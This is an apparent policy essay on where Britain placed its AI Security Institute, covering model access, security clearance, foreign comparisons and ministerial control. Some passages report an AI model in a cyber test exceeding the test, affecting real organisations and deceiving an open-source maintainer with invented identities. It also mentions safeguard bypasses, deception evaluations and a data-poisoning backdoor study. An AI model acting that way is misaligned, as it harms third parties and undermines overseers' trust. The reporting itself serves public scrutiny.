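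The 2024 exemptions also depended on political priority. DSIT won them partly by telling the Commission that the work was urgent. A less favoured team in the same department would have had a weaker case.

Ministers would have found it harder to give the Turing Institute a place near the centre of government. On its recruitment page, AISI promises direct influence on how governments deal with frontier AI and the chance to work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser. For recruits giving up much higher pay elsewhere, that may have been the main attraction. But ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already recruited specialists in testing models, so some people with these skills were willing to work outside government.

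Placing the unit in a ministry may have helped most by making the Prime Minister's support easier to keep. Sunak could lend Ilott to a unit that reported to him and expect to hear when something went wrong. He would have had less reason to keep lending staff and clearing obstacles for a charity whose trustees could turn down his requests.

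## Access to unreleased models and classified knowledge

A testing team needs access to models, and for the most dangerous subjects it also needs classified information to judge the results. DSIT based its argument that only a government could do the work on the need for classified information. But AISI's publicly known difficulties were in getting access to models.

### What cleared officials know

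If a language model explains how to grow a dangerous microbe, a biologist can check whether the explanation is accurate. To judge whether it would help an attacker, testers also need to know which steps people have failed at before and how much a determined person could already find out without the model. Governments learn this from investigating plots and from their own defence laboratories, and they keep much of it secret because it would help attackers too.

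Cyber attacks raise a similar problem. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the flaw may be new, or hostile states may already be exploiting it. People with access to classified intelligence are much better placed to tell which.

The tests may also need protecting, because a list of questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon, with the correct answers, would help anyone who wanted to make one. So some testers need security clearance and secure computers and offices.

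Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that some experts in the British state had "devoted their lives" to protecting the country from cyber and biological attacks, and he wanted AI researchers to work with them. The three security officials on the Taskforce's first advisory board were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Keast-Butler and Collins were still on the board in May 2024, when AISI published its fourth progress report.

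These members could tell the Taskforce which threats worried them most and ask their own staff to help, though an advisory board does not run tests. Hogarth did not explain in his first two progress reports how cleared officials and AI researchers worked together day to day. The board is therefore good evidence of the Taskforce's senior support from the security services, but weak evidence of how much secret information its researchers saw.

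The claim by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that "only governments" could run national security tests was too strong. In the same paper, DSIT said its tests of dangerous abilities would draw on expertise inside and outside government. The Taskforce's partners included RAND and Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy.

AI companies also run such tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It was somewhat uncertain, but did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Classified information might have reduced that uncertainty. A security-cleared team can probably improve on a company's tests, but Anthropic was able to recognise that its model was dangerous without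 being part of a government.

### The Turing Institute's security partners

The Turing Institute already had a defence and security programme and described itself as MI5's first public partner. Neil Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the institute had been "very active" in convening security work, though he thought the Ministry of Defence might be a better home for it. He suspected that a lot of this work was already going on with Britain's intelligence allies.

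These links are evidence that an organisation did not have to be part of a ministry to work with the secret services. The British state often shares secrets with organisations it does not own. For example, private companies with cleared staff and secure premises build its nuclear submarines. In the United States, RAND does classified research for the government.

But the institute's partnerships probably did not give it everything it needed to test frontier models. An agency can share what a project requires without giving a partner general access to its knowledge. MI5 deals mainly with terrorists and foreign spies in Britain. Much of the state's knowledge of cyber attacks is at GCHQ, and much of its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons is at the Ministry of Defence's laboratory at Porton Down. The institute had contacts with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, but had published no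 research that combined their knowledge with tests of the largest language models.

The institute's offices were in the British Library, and it relied heavily on part-time academics. A team with security clearance would have needed separate offices and computers, and rules about what it could tell its colleagues. DSIT would have faced some of the same problems, because it also had to bring in academics and people from AI companies, but a ministry already has staff who arrange clearances and look after secret material.

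Lawrence's experience suggests that outsiders found it hard to get security officials involved. He had chaired a group that collected ideas for the Taskforce on DSIT's behalf, but it produced none on defence. He told the committee that such ideas were very difficult to get from that community. Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister, so he could probably get the attention of the head of GCHQ more easily than a professor or charity director could.

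Ministers could have dealt with most of these problems. They answer to Parliament for MI5 and GCHQ, and they could have asked both to support a team at the Turing Institute. The institute mainly lacked secure facilities for this work, a clear instruction from ministers to do it, and staff who knew how to test frontier models, though the Taskforce also started without such staff.

### Promises and first tests, 2023 to 2025

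In June 2023, three months after ministers announced the Taskforce, AI companies promised access to their models. According to Tech Monitor, the promise covered early versions of new models and applied to the Taskforce "and any of its associated researchers". If that is accurate, the companies had accepted that people outside the civil service might use their unreleased models, and those people could have included researchers at the Turing Institute.

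Tech Monitor also reported that the institute would keep working on broader AI safety and standards through its AI Standards Hub. So by June at least one journalist understood that the two organisations would have different jobs. The article did not say who had decided this or whether the institute had asked for access to models.

The promised access was slow to arrive. In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to "deep model access" so that its researchers would not be held back. At the end of October, it was still working with the companies to "secure" that access. In November, DSIT said it would ask the companies to give AISI the access they had promised the Taskforce, so officials apparently did not assume that the promise would carry over automatically.

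AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but in April Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given it anything close to pre-release access. The companies had made a public promise without publishing detailed terms, so outsiders could not easily tell whether anyone had broken it.

The first full results appeared in November 2024, 17 months after the promise. AISI and its new American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They published a similar test of OpenAI's o1 in December. The institutes examined the models' skills in biology, cyber attacks and software development, and found them broadly similar to those of models already available, although o1 solved some cryptography problems that the others had not. They also tested Claude's safeguards and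 routinely found ways round them.

By 2025 the companies were giving AISI much more than finished models to test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal security information by that September. It said the researchers had also tried to defeat early safeguards, and that it had changed its defences as a result.

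This cooperation was still voluntary. Whittaker used that word in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* to describe the work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported with AISI and its American counterpart in October 2025. The British government also signed agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July, but neither was legally binding. They covered the use of AI in public services as well as safety, so ministers were offering the companies possible government business as well as testing.

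Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. DSIT is reporting on its own unit, but Anthropic's changes to its safeguards suggest that the tests were useful. A company has a good reason to share a model with people who can find its weaknesses before criminals do, whether or not those people work for a government.

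### American restrictions in 2026

In June 2026 the American government began to limit who could use the newest models. Anthropic withdrew access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The two are versions of the same model, and Mythos has weaker safeguards for approved users. The temporary restrictions essentially banned foreign users (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026).

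AISI was able to test Mythos 5 when Anthropic was otherwise offering it only to selected American organisations. In one cyber test, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards against cyber attacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

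AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of its 122 tests. Ticong reports that one AI agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

Anthropic trusted AISI with a version of the model unavailable to ordinary users, so AISI could learn how the model behaved without its usual restrictions. But the incident weakens the argument that a government team is a safer place for such work than a charity. AISI has since stopped leaving the internet connected by default. If the Turing Institute had made the same mistake, critics might well have used it to argue that the work belonged in government.

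On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. Similar American organisations had received access, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kelly. Kelly called this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, though the delays of 2024 suggest that AISI had missed some earlier models.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. An official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed Politico's report.

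American pressure is the most likely reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but it does not fully explain the decision. Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 under similar restrictions, so the policy may have been less consistent than the American official suggested. Anthropic might also have become more cautious after the incident AISI reported in August, but nobody involved is known to have given that as a reason.

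By 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the White House had dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A request from a foreign government had interrupted relationships that AISI had spent more than two years building with the companies.

### METR and Apollo Research

Private evaluators tested unreleased models before the British government did. Before ministers announced the Taskforce, ARC Evals had tested early versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released the day after the announcement. ARC Evals ran the tests to see whether the model could copy itself and obtain resources without human help. It did not have the final version and could not train the model further to draw out hidden abilities.

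ARC Evals later became METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 when AISI could not. Anthropic says METR used the model for ten business days and could read its written reasoning. METR also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and written answers to its questions, and interviewed a member of staff. It had another source of information that it could not disclose, which suggests that a private evaluator can be trusted with some secrets too. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably carry out AI research projects lasting several weeks on its own.

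METR was studying whether AI could automate AI research, a question that takes little or no classified knowledge to study. It ran only a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. AISI's access in 2025 seems to have been deeper, at least for testing safeguards, but neither organisation has published enough detail for a full comparison.

Apollo Research is a closer comparison for the Turing Institute because it is based in London and is not part of the government. In 2024, only a year after it was founded, it tested OpenAI's o1 before release to see whether the model would deceive people in pursuit of a goal. Its staff already specialised in such tests, which was probably more useful to OpenAI than a connection with the British state.

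A British organisation outside government could therefore get access to unreleased models if it had skills that the companies wanted. In 2023 the Turing Institute was better known than Apollo, but it had done much less of this work. Its lack of experience was probably a bigger obstacle than its status as a charity.

### What government status added

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would require legislation. AISI also has no say over whether a company releases a model. Like METR and Apollo, it has to persuade companies to cooperate.

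The Prime Minister's support almost certainly helped secure the first promises of access. Sunak could speak directly to the heads of the companies and announce what they had agreed, which made it more embarrassing for them to back out. The director of a charity could not have done this alone. But Sunak could have asked for the same access for a team at the Turing Institute, particularly if the promise already covered the Taskforce's outside researchers.

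A government can also negotiate with other governments. Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, met Donald Trump in New York on 22 September 2026, two days before Politico reported the White House's request. It is not publicly known whether they discussed AISI, or why the White House changed its position. British diplomacy may have helped, but ministers could also have asked for a British charity's access to be restored. The June restrictions would have covered a charity too, because they applied to foreign users in general.

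In 2023, companies may also have hoped that cooperating would help them avoid strict laws. Sunak had presented government testing as an alternative to rushing into regulation, and AISI was part of the department that would probably have written any new rules. This cannot have been a very strong incentive, since several companies were still not sharing models in spring 2024.

Secrecy probably mattered less. Companies want to be sure that testers will not leak their plans or let anyone steal their models. Government staff work under strict rules, but METR and Apollo had evidently satisfied the companies without being bound by those rules.

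AISI's connection with the security services was probably the most valuable thing it could offer. Neither the companies' own specialists nor private evaluators knew everything the state knew about attackers. This classified knowledge therefore helped AISI get access to models as well as test them.

### A cleared team at the Turing Institute

With strong government support, a security-cleared team at the Turing Institute could probably have had most of the access that AISI obtained. Ministers would have had to ask GCHQ and the defence laboratories to work with the team, and ask the companies to include it in their promises. The institute would have had to build secure offices and recruit people who could test frontier models. AISI published its first full pre-release test in November 2024, so the institute could have spent well over a year preparing and still matched that date.

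Some access would have been harder to arrange for a team inside the Turing Institute. The security services might have shared less with a team whose employer they could not instruct, especially if results had to pass through the institute's managers. Ministers would have needed an agreement on who could see the findings and who decided what to publish. A company might also have worried about giving an unreleased model to an institute with 13 member universities, though it could have insisted that only the cleared team use it.

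Ministers could instead have given the tests that needed secret information to a small government team and the rest to a team at the Turing Institute. But both teams would have needed the same unreleased models, and in 2023 and early 2024 the government was struggling to get them for one team.

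## Where other countries placed their AI safety institutes

By the end of 2025, at least eight other countries had set up or announced AI safety institutes. They placed them in several kinds of host organisation, so their experience is the closest thing to a test of what might have happened if Britain had put its team elsewhere. It cannot help explain the original British decision, because none of these institutes existed in March 2023.

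Canada is the most useful comparison. It had strong AI institutes outside government and gave them part of the safety work, but it kept a ministry in control.

### Four kinds of host

When governments founded their institutes, they chose among four arrangements:

- **A ministry:** Britain and Australia.
- **An existing government agency:** the United States, which used its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Japan, which used an agency that promotes information technology.
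- **A university or research institute:** Singapore, which chose a centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea, which chose a state-funded electronics laboratory.
- **A network joining a government office to research bodies:** Canada, France and India.

Britain announced in July 2026 that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, and the American institute has been renamed twice. Canada's institute still has its original name and host.

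Singapore came closest to the option of using the Turing Institute, because in 2024 its government gave the job to an existing research centre. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, Singapore and Britain have led joint tests of AI models in several languages, with Canada contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. So a country can help lead international testing without putting its institute in a ministry. But the case for a government team was strongest for tests that require secret knowledge of weapons, which checking how a model behaves in Farsi does not.

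France included Inria, its national computing research institute, in its AI safety network, but put two government offices in charge, one for national security and one for business.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical bodies inside government that worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. The paper also reported a criticism that such institutes might duplicate existing organisations. It did not test whether a different host would have done the job better.

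### Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia

The table shows the number of months from the first public announcement to the first test results. Britain's count starts with the announcement of the Taskforce, whose job did not yet include testing unreleased models.

| Country | Host | Announced | First full test results | Budget | Known to have tested unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
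| Britain | DSIT, then the Cabinet Office | March 2023 | November 2024 (20 months) | £66 million a year | Yes |
| United States | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | November 2023 | November 2024 (12 months) | US$10 million a year | Yes |
| Canada | The innovation ministry, with outside research bodies | April 2024 | February 2025 (10 months) | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million more promised in 2026 | No |
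| Australia | The industry and science ministry | November 2025 | None known | A$29.9 million over four years | No |

The dates misleadingly make Britain look slowest. The American institute published its first results jointly with AISI, and Canada's first results came from a joint exercise with other institutes. Both could use methods and contacts that Britain had spent more than a year developing. If the count starts when Sunak announced AISI in October 2023, Britain took about as long as the United States.

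The budgets differ so much that they could explain most of the differences in what the institutes have done. Canada's original budget is about C$10 million a year, roughly a twelfth of AISI's, and an institute with that little money would probably test fewer models whichever organisation housed it. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, but no comparable figures are available for the other three.

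Britain also had advantages unrelated to its budget or choice of host institution. Google DeepMind was in London, so AISI could recruit people who had worked on frontier models without asking them to move countries. Britain also started first, when companies had no other government's testers to deal with and wanted to attend the summit Sunak was about to host.

The later choices were not independent of the British one either. François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, first showed interest in a Canadian institute at the Bletchley summit, in an interview with The Logic, a Canadian business news site. In Australia, Shepparton News reported that Senator David Pocock had complained about the institute's small budget, which included only A$3.5 million for its first financial year. The minister, Tim Ayres, replied that Australia was deliberately setting up the institute inside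 the relevant department, "much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes". If Australia copied Britain, its choice is poor evidence that a ministry is the best place for the work.

Governments may also have chosen hosts to suit the work they wanted done. A government has good reason to choose a university if it mainly wants open research, or to keep the team close to its security services if it is worried about weapons. Institutes with different hosts would then do different work even if the host had no effect on it.

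### The American institute at NIST

The United States placed its AI safety institute inside an existing organisation, NIST, which is the government's measurement laboratory and also writes technical standards. NIST had published a framework for managing the risks of AI in January 2023, ten months before the government announced the institute. NIST's nearest British equivalent is the National Physical Laboratory, which is also a measurement laboratory, rather than the Turing Institute.

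Within a year, the institute at NIST had tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude alongside AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the US institute's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. This is fair evidence that an existing agency could get access to new models without British levels of funding. But the main developers were American and had more reason to cooperate with their own government than with a foreign one.

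In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented as a turn away from regulation. Britain had dropped "safety" from AISI's name four months earlier. The new American name reflected the administration's priorities, but the centre stayed at NIST and continued testing. Anthropic and OpenAI were still reporting joint work with it that September.

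ABC News reported that officials hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director took over temporarily. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It also had less to do with NIST in practice. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. In November,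 ABC News reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre still belonged to the Commerce Department.

Congress had not given the centre a permanent legal basis. In June 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would do so, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

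NIST gave the centre experience in measurement but could not guarantee it money or stable leadership. AISI had no statutory basis and was not part of an established agency, yet it had a larger budget and fewer changes of leadership. The difference probably has more to do with how much each government wanted the work than with whether the institute sat in a ministry or an agency. Hiring at the Taskforce had likewise depended on Downing Street's interest.

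### Who does what in Canada

Canada was more likely than other countries to hand AI safety to an outside institute. It had three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Mila in Montreal, which Blair and Hague had held up as an example to the Turing Institute. It also had the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that already ran the national AI strategy for the government.

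Canada's government put C$50 million for a safety institute in its April 2024 budget and launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute on 12 November. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) describes how ministers divided the work among three bodies. An office in the innovation ministry oversees the research agenda and deals with other countries. CIFAR pays for research that scientists propose themselves. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses, in subjects such as cybersecurity.

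CIFAR received C$27 million, more than half of the original budget. Catherine Régis of the University of Montreal and Mila and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute direct its programme. A research council advises them. Its nine members came from the three AI institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. CIFAR announced the members on 3 February 2025, less than three months after the launch.

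Canada could move that quickly because it was asking people only to advise, not to change jobs. CIFAR told applicants that the council would meet monthly by video call and members would get a small annual honorarium. This was a good way to choose research projects, but it would have been a poor way to test a new model in the few weeks before its release, for the same reason that the AI Council's network could not have done it in Britain.

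*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. That is an average of C$200,000 each, and less than half of the C$5.4 million CIFAR would spend each year if it spread its C$27 million evenly over five years. One project is building a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns. Mila is studying the risks of companion chatbots to vulnerable users, and the Vector Institute compared the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Two longer projects deal with fake evidence in the courts and with models that handle some dialects badly.

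Much of this resembles the work on misinformation and online abuse that Innes described to the House of Lords in 2023. The Turing Institute could probably have done research like this from the start, without secure offices or access to unreleased models.

The government's own projects are more varied than the division suggests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada counted 13, including work on detecting deepfakes, making robots safer, understanding the risks of autonomous AI agents and developing tests for models. A university could have done some of these just as easily. Canada seems to have kept them in a government laboratory mainly because ministers wanted to choose the subjects, and partly because the subjects were sensitive.

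### Canada's dealings with AI companies

Canada's ministry and its minister handle the important relationships with companies. The institute has signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models. A senior official told The Logic that, when the institute opened, officials had not decided whether it would try to test models before release. There is no public record that it has done so.

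The Canadian institute's best-known dealings with a company followed the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer from ChatGPT for worrying conversations but had not alerted the police. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met OpenAI's chief executive in March and warned that all options were open. The government then said that Solomon would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office. On 10 April Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

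Solomon did not explain what the protocols were, and they may have been written procedures rather than a model. Still, the institute got access after a minister who could propose new laws put pressure on the company. Mila's scientists could not have made the same threat. But Solomon could have asked OpenAI to admit researchers from Mila, just as Sunak could have asked companies to admit a team at the Turing Institute.

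The Canadian government has also gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Solomon called this an important step for the country's cyber protection, according to BetaKit's *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?*. It is not clear whether the safety institute has tested the model.

### What Canada's choice implies for the Turing Institute

In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Canadian ministers have since promised C$50 million to expand the institute so that it can track new risks, do more technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". They may have concluded that research grants had left them without enough testers of their own, but they may equally have been responding to more capable models and to Tumbler Ridge.

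The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (October 2026) paired Canada's strengths in AI research with Britain's expertise in testing. This is diplomatic language, but it matches what each institute has published. The strengths roughly reflect what each country paid for, since Britain hired a large team of testers and Canada funded researchers where they already worked. The two governments also agreed to share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

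Canada has also funded AISI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to the Government of Canada (2025), it contributed C$1 million in July 2025 through CIFAR, a charity. So a charity can work closely with a safety institute inside another country's government, at least on research that is not secret.

Canada's choice weakens the idea that Britain worked inside government mainly because of the Turing Institute's faults. Canada's AI institutes were better regarded than the Turing, yet its ministers still kept the research agenda and the company relationships in a ministry. They may have been partly copying Britain, but ministers in both countries probably also wanted a team they could direct. A stronger Turing Institute might therefore have won a larger share of the work in 2023, but not control of it.

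Canada kept control in a ministry while still giving its national institutes a role. Britain could similarly have kept the most dangerous tests in AISI and paid the Turing Institute to study effects on society. CIFAR's share was roughly £15 million over five years, about as much as the Turing Institute's core grant for a single year in 2023.

The Turing Institute would have been less suited than CIFAR to handing out the money. CIFAR was already used to funding researchers at rival institutes, whereas some British universities saw the Turing Institute as a competitor for grants. It would have been easier to pay the institute for research by its own staff and let UKRI fund everyone else.

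## Ministerial control, independence and public trust

Critics of putting AISI inside a ministry objected to the same ministerial control that probably attracted ministers to the idea. AISI has no trustees and no statute of its own, so ministers can change its remit, hold back its findings or close it. They also want AI companies to invest in Britain, which gives them a reason not to offend the companies whose models AISI tests.

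### Complaints in 2023

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor who studies government procurement, made an early version of this case the day after Hogarth's appointment. In a March 2023 white paper, the government had planned to leave existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. In *What's the rush*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) complained that ministers were now moving money and practical power away from those regulators, who were already short of resources. The Taskforce had £100 million, and ministers were also spending £31 million on an academic centre for responsible AI. He thought such projects could be worthwhile, but not at the regulators' expense.

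Sanchez-Graells also objected to what he called regulation by Twitter. Sunak had tweeted about a strategy for safe AI that he could not find in any official document, and Hogarth had used a Google form to find people who wanted to work with the Taskforce. Sanchez-Graells could not tell how ministers had chosen Hogarth. He feared that the rush would lead officials to break the rules on contracts, subsidies or recruitment, as he thought they had when buying protective equipment during the pandemic.

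Sanchez-Graells was right that ministers were making policy by announcement. They created the Taskforce and later changed its job without asking Parliament to vote on either. He was partly wrong about the timing. He wondered whether ministers had put the Taskforce together in the few weeks after the white paper, but they had announced it about two weeks before. His fears about rule-breaking also look exaggerated, given that there were checks on Hogarth's investments and that the July contract used an existing supplier agreement. However, that contract was a tiny part of the budget.

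The complaint is stronger about money than about legal power. AISI never became a regulator, and the existing regulators kept all their powers. But in February 2024 the government gave them £10 million to build their AI expertise, a tenth of the Taskforce's starting budget. Choosing the Turing Institute would not have helped the regulators, because it was not a regulator either.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

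Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary after the 2024 election, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. AISI would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI. The government said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

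Three days earlier the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle may well have been trying to please Washington, but the new name also described much of what AISI already did, since Hogarth had put cyber and biological attacks first in 2023.

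The clearest loss was testing for bias, which DSIT's original plans for AISI had included. Research on manipulation continued. In one experiment, published in *Science* and included on the AI Security Institute's website, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Work on loss of control continued too, and in July 2025 AISI launched the alignment research fund that Canada helped to pay for.

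AISI's work therefore changed less than the announcement suggested. But ministers had dropped a whole subject in a day, and nobody at AISI had the legal standing to refuse. Ministers could have dropped research on loss of control in the same way.

### Kyle's letter to the Turing Institute

Less than five months later, in early July 2025, Kyle wrote to Gurr that defence and national security should become the core of the Turing Institute's work and that it needed leaders with a suitable background. He added that the government could review the institute's longer-term funding the following year. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw the funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

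Innes and Gurr replied publicly on 15 August, agreeing to "step up" the institute's defence work and to build closer relationships with the security services at executive and board level. Times Higher Education reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver its mission. Innes announced in September that she would step down.

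As a charity, the institute had the right to refuse, but refusing would have put a £100 million grant at risk, and its trustees gave way in about six weeks. Charity status did slow ministers down. In April 2026, nine months after Kyle's letter, UKRI's reviewers still thought the institute was poorly aligned with its new purpose, whereas AISI had adopted its new priorities as soon as ministers announced them. The institute's other funders also gave it some protection. Innes and Gurr said that work on health and the environment would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

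A frontier AI safety team at the Turing Institute would probably have survived Kyle's letter, because he wanted more work on security. Researchers there who studied bias or the effects of AI on society would have been more exposed, as their counterparts at AISI were. A charity with a large endowment might have resisted, but nobody was offering to pay for one, and the Turing Institute depended on the same government for funding as AISI did.

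### What AISI publishes and what it withholds

AISI publishes a good deal of research, including comparisons of the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the best closed models. AISI reports that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. It also gives away Inspect, its testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, so outsiders can examine some of AISI's methods.

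AISI is more guarded about results that might help an attacker or embarrass a company. In its first published round of tests, in May 2024, it replaced the names of five models with colours. Readers could learn that a model had given expert-level answers about chemistry and biology, but not which company had made it. AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the joint reports with its American counterpart later that year.

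There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous, and companies would probably stop sharing unreleased models if AISI published their trade secrets. But a minister who wanted to hide an awkward finding could give the same reasons. Freedom of information law covers AISI because it is part of a ministry, but officials can refuse requests on grounds of national security or commercial confidentiality.

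Private evaluators have a similar problem with companies. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons business and science committee, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's recent report. He was apparently referring to METR's report on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR does not answer to ministers, but it still could not publish everything it had learned. A team at the Turing Institute would probably have had to accept similar terms to get access.

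### AISI's legal footing and its scrutiny by Parliament

The Labour government once planned to give AISI more independence. In November 2024, Kyle said he would bring in a law that would make companies' voluntary promises on testing binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run day to day. Two years later, Parliament had passed no such law.

An arm's-length body can work closely with ministers. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the economic forecasts that the Chancellor uses, but Parliament has given it a legal duty to publish them and complete discretion over how it makes them. A similar law for AISI could require it to publish its main conclusions, leaving out dangerous details and trade secrets. That would protect its findings better than charity status alone, because a charity's trustees can also decide to withhold them.

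Without such a law, Parliament mostly supervises AISI through ministers. MPs and peers can question them and call AISI's leaders to give evidence, as they did with Hogarth. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risks. They included no legal power over access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no duty to report serious incidents and no power to stop a dangerous system. These are mainly gaps in the law rather than faults in AISI, but they limit what AISI can do, however good its tests are.

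The move to the Cabinet Office may complicate this scrutiny. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee formally examines the department that took over most of DSIT's science work, while a different committee normally covers the Cabinet Office. Select committees often look beyond their own departments, but the MPs who know most about AISI may now have a weaker claim to question its ministers.

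### Grants and work with the Turing Institute

AISI has kept some ties to outside researchers by funding them. In May 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for AISI to fund research on how society could withstand the risks of AI, with UKRI and the Turing Institute as partners. The alignment fund began with £15 million in 2025.

The Turing Institute has also worked with AISI on frontier AI research. In October 2025, a team from AISI, Anthropic, the institute and several universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.). They trained language models of several sizes on data that included a small number of malicious documents. About 250 were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase, even when the model was more than 20 times the size of the smallest. Many people had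 assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be much harder with a large model.

By 2025, some of the institute's researchers could contribute to useful experiments on the security of language models. The study shows that ministers did not have to choose between the institute and AISI for every project, although it does not show that the institute could have led such work in 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to work with the research agency ARIA on ways to verify how companies develop AI, but warn against turning AISI into a research funder. AISI's technical staff are scarce, and UKRI already employs people to run grant competitions.

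### Public trust

Few people have probably heard of AISI, so polls about AI in general are the nearest evidence on whether the public trusts it. The Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, surveyed about 3,500 British adults for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of these, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that could cause serious harm.

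These answers suggest that people want public bodies to have power over AI companies, which fits Hogarth's argument for neutral testing. But the answers do not show that people want the testers to work in a ministry. AISI also cannot take a product off the market, which is the power the public valued most in the survey.

### More money and more calls for regulation

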